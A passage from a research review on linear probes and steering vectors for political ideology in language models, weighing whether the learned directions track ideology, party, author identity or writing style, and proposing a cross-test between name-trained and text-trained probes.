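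The tweets also contain names. The dataset stores the author's handle separately, but there is no mention of removing handles from the text. One tweet from Ed Markey's account describes a bill as his and Ayanna Pressley's, which nearly identifies him. Another uses the hashtag for Joni Ernst's tour of Iowa's 99 counties. Many more mention "Democrats" or "President Biden" in a way that reveals the author's side without arguing about policy.

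Splitting the data by member would solve the first problem. Researchers could also measure its size by giving each member a random party, labelling all of that member's tweets with it, and retraining the probe with the original split. Random labels have nothing to do with politics, so an AUC clearly above 0.5 would have to come from the probe recognizing authors.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, used political statements instead of politicians. They had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about each of 970 news headlines, covering economics, foreign affairs, civil liberties and social issues. Linear probes on eight models learned to tell the left-leaning statements from the right-leaning ones, with average accuracies between 92% and 96% at the best layers.

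GPT-4o wrote all of these statements from short definitions, such as "equality" and "market" for economics, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o's stock phrases. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested them on statements based on an online political quiz and a media-bias survey. A probe trained on a single left–right axis became less accurate on this text, while the probes for separate areas stayed accurate.

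In a late layer of Llama-3-8B, the directions for different issue areas were only weakly related. This is some evidence against a single scale for every issue, because a model that used one should have similar directions for taxes and for civil liberties. But two probes can point in different directions and still share a component, since each also learns the details of its own topic. A more informative test would be to train a probe only on economic statements and see how well it orders statements about abortion.

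### Vocabulary, positions and party

Steering may change only how the model sounds. When Zhang had Llama-2 rewrite political statements in neutral language while steering it left, a sentence about transgender students gained the phrase "systemic oppression". In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an immigration essay the model wrote while steered right warned against "socialism or globalism". Raters who judge a writer's ideology will notice such words even if the writer's position stays the same, as it did on the ADVANCE Act.

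Format can also affect scores. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) applied the tweet-trained direction to 84 sentence openings, from "Abortion access in America should be" to "The best way to cook a steak is". Llama-3.1's average score was 0.169, further right than the average Republican tweet (0.080), although its completions were balanced. Most of the 0.169 was a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet.

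Tam then used a sparse autoencoder to find which features contributed to the rest. On 83 of the 84 openings, the largest contribution came from a feature for formal, structured writing with numbered points and cited statistics. Of the 20 tweets that activated it most, 18 were by Republicans. The chat version of Llama-3.1 tends to write in this style, so part of its apparent slant came from how it formats its answers.

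Steering also changes the positions a model takes, so style can't explain everything. Without steering, Llama-2 supported same-sex marriage. When steered to the right, it wrote that marriage should be between a man and a woman, though in one essay it first said that everyone should be free to marry whom they choose. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, steering along the tweet-trained direction changed the description of Medicare for All from a fairer way to provide health care to a nightmare for taxpayers. Hu and colleagues steered Mistral from criticizing inherited wealth to defending it.

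These examples answer the objection about vocabulary but not the one about party, because Republicans and Democrats differ in their positions as well as their language. The tweet-trained direction seems closely tied to the parties. Steering along it made Llama-3.1 invent quotations from real politicians, including the Republican Mo Brooks when steered right and the Democrat Harry Reid when steered left. Steering also failed at times. For example, when steered right, the model argued that a law adding judges to the Supreme Court would be constitutional.

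Issues that divide a party would be a better test. Free trade is a traditional conservative cause, but many Republicans have supported tariffs since Donald Trump's first term. If steering right made a model defend free trade more strongly, the direction would fit conservative ideology better than Republican loyalty. If the direction represents ideology, steering far enough left should also make the model criticize Democratic leaders as too moderate, not just praise them more. Researchers would need to rate the model's position on each issue separately from its tone, and repeat the steering with random directions of the same size.

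### The missing comparison

The most direct test would train one probe on names and another on text, then apply each to the other's data. Existing studies include only part of this test.

| Probe trained on | Tested on names | Tested on text |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.854 for both parties together (Llama-2) | Selected essay excerpts, with no measure of accuracy |
| Text | No published test | AUC of 0.935 for the author's party (Llama-3.1) |

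Zhang concedes in the thesis that the lawmaker direction probably mixes ideology with recognition of politicians and party, and proposes training a probe on party manifestos to see whether it can identify politicians' parties from their names. That would be a useful part of the missing test, but a direction that represented only whether someone is Republican would also pass, so the comparison has to be made within each party.

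Llama-3.1-8B would be a convenient model because researchers have already trained both kinds of probe on it. They would need to refit both on the same attention heads, using the same half of Congress for training. They should remove names, handles and home states from the text and label each statement by how left-wing or right-wing it is, because a probe trained only on party is unlikely to learn finer differences. They would then correlate each probe's scores for the other half of Congress with DW-NOMINATE, separately among Democrats and among Republicans, using both the members' names and the average of their tweets.

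Suppose the name-trained probe ordered Democrats' names with a correlation of 0.42. If the text-trained probe reached 0.35 on the same names, the model would have to represent those politicians and anonymous arguments similarly, and in more detail than party alone. That would be strong evidence for a common scale, though individual positions such as support for gun control could also link a politician to an argument. A correlation near zero would suggest that the name-trained probe orders members of the same party using facts about people that the model doesn't use to represent arguments.

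If a probe trained on tweets failed on politicians' names, the result would be harder to interpret than a success, because a probe trained on finished text might not work at the end of a prompt, where the statement has yet to be written. Researchers could check this by testing the probe on the same prompt with an invented politician and a description of that politician's views. Even a success might be modest, since GPT-3.5's scores for Republican senators' names and for their tweets had a correlation of 0.47 at best.
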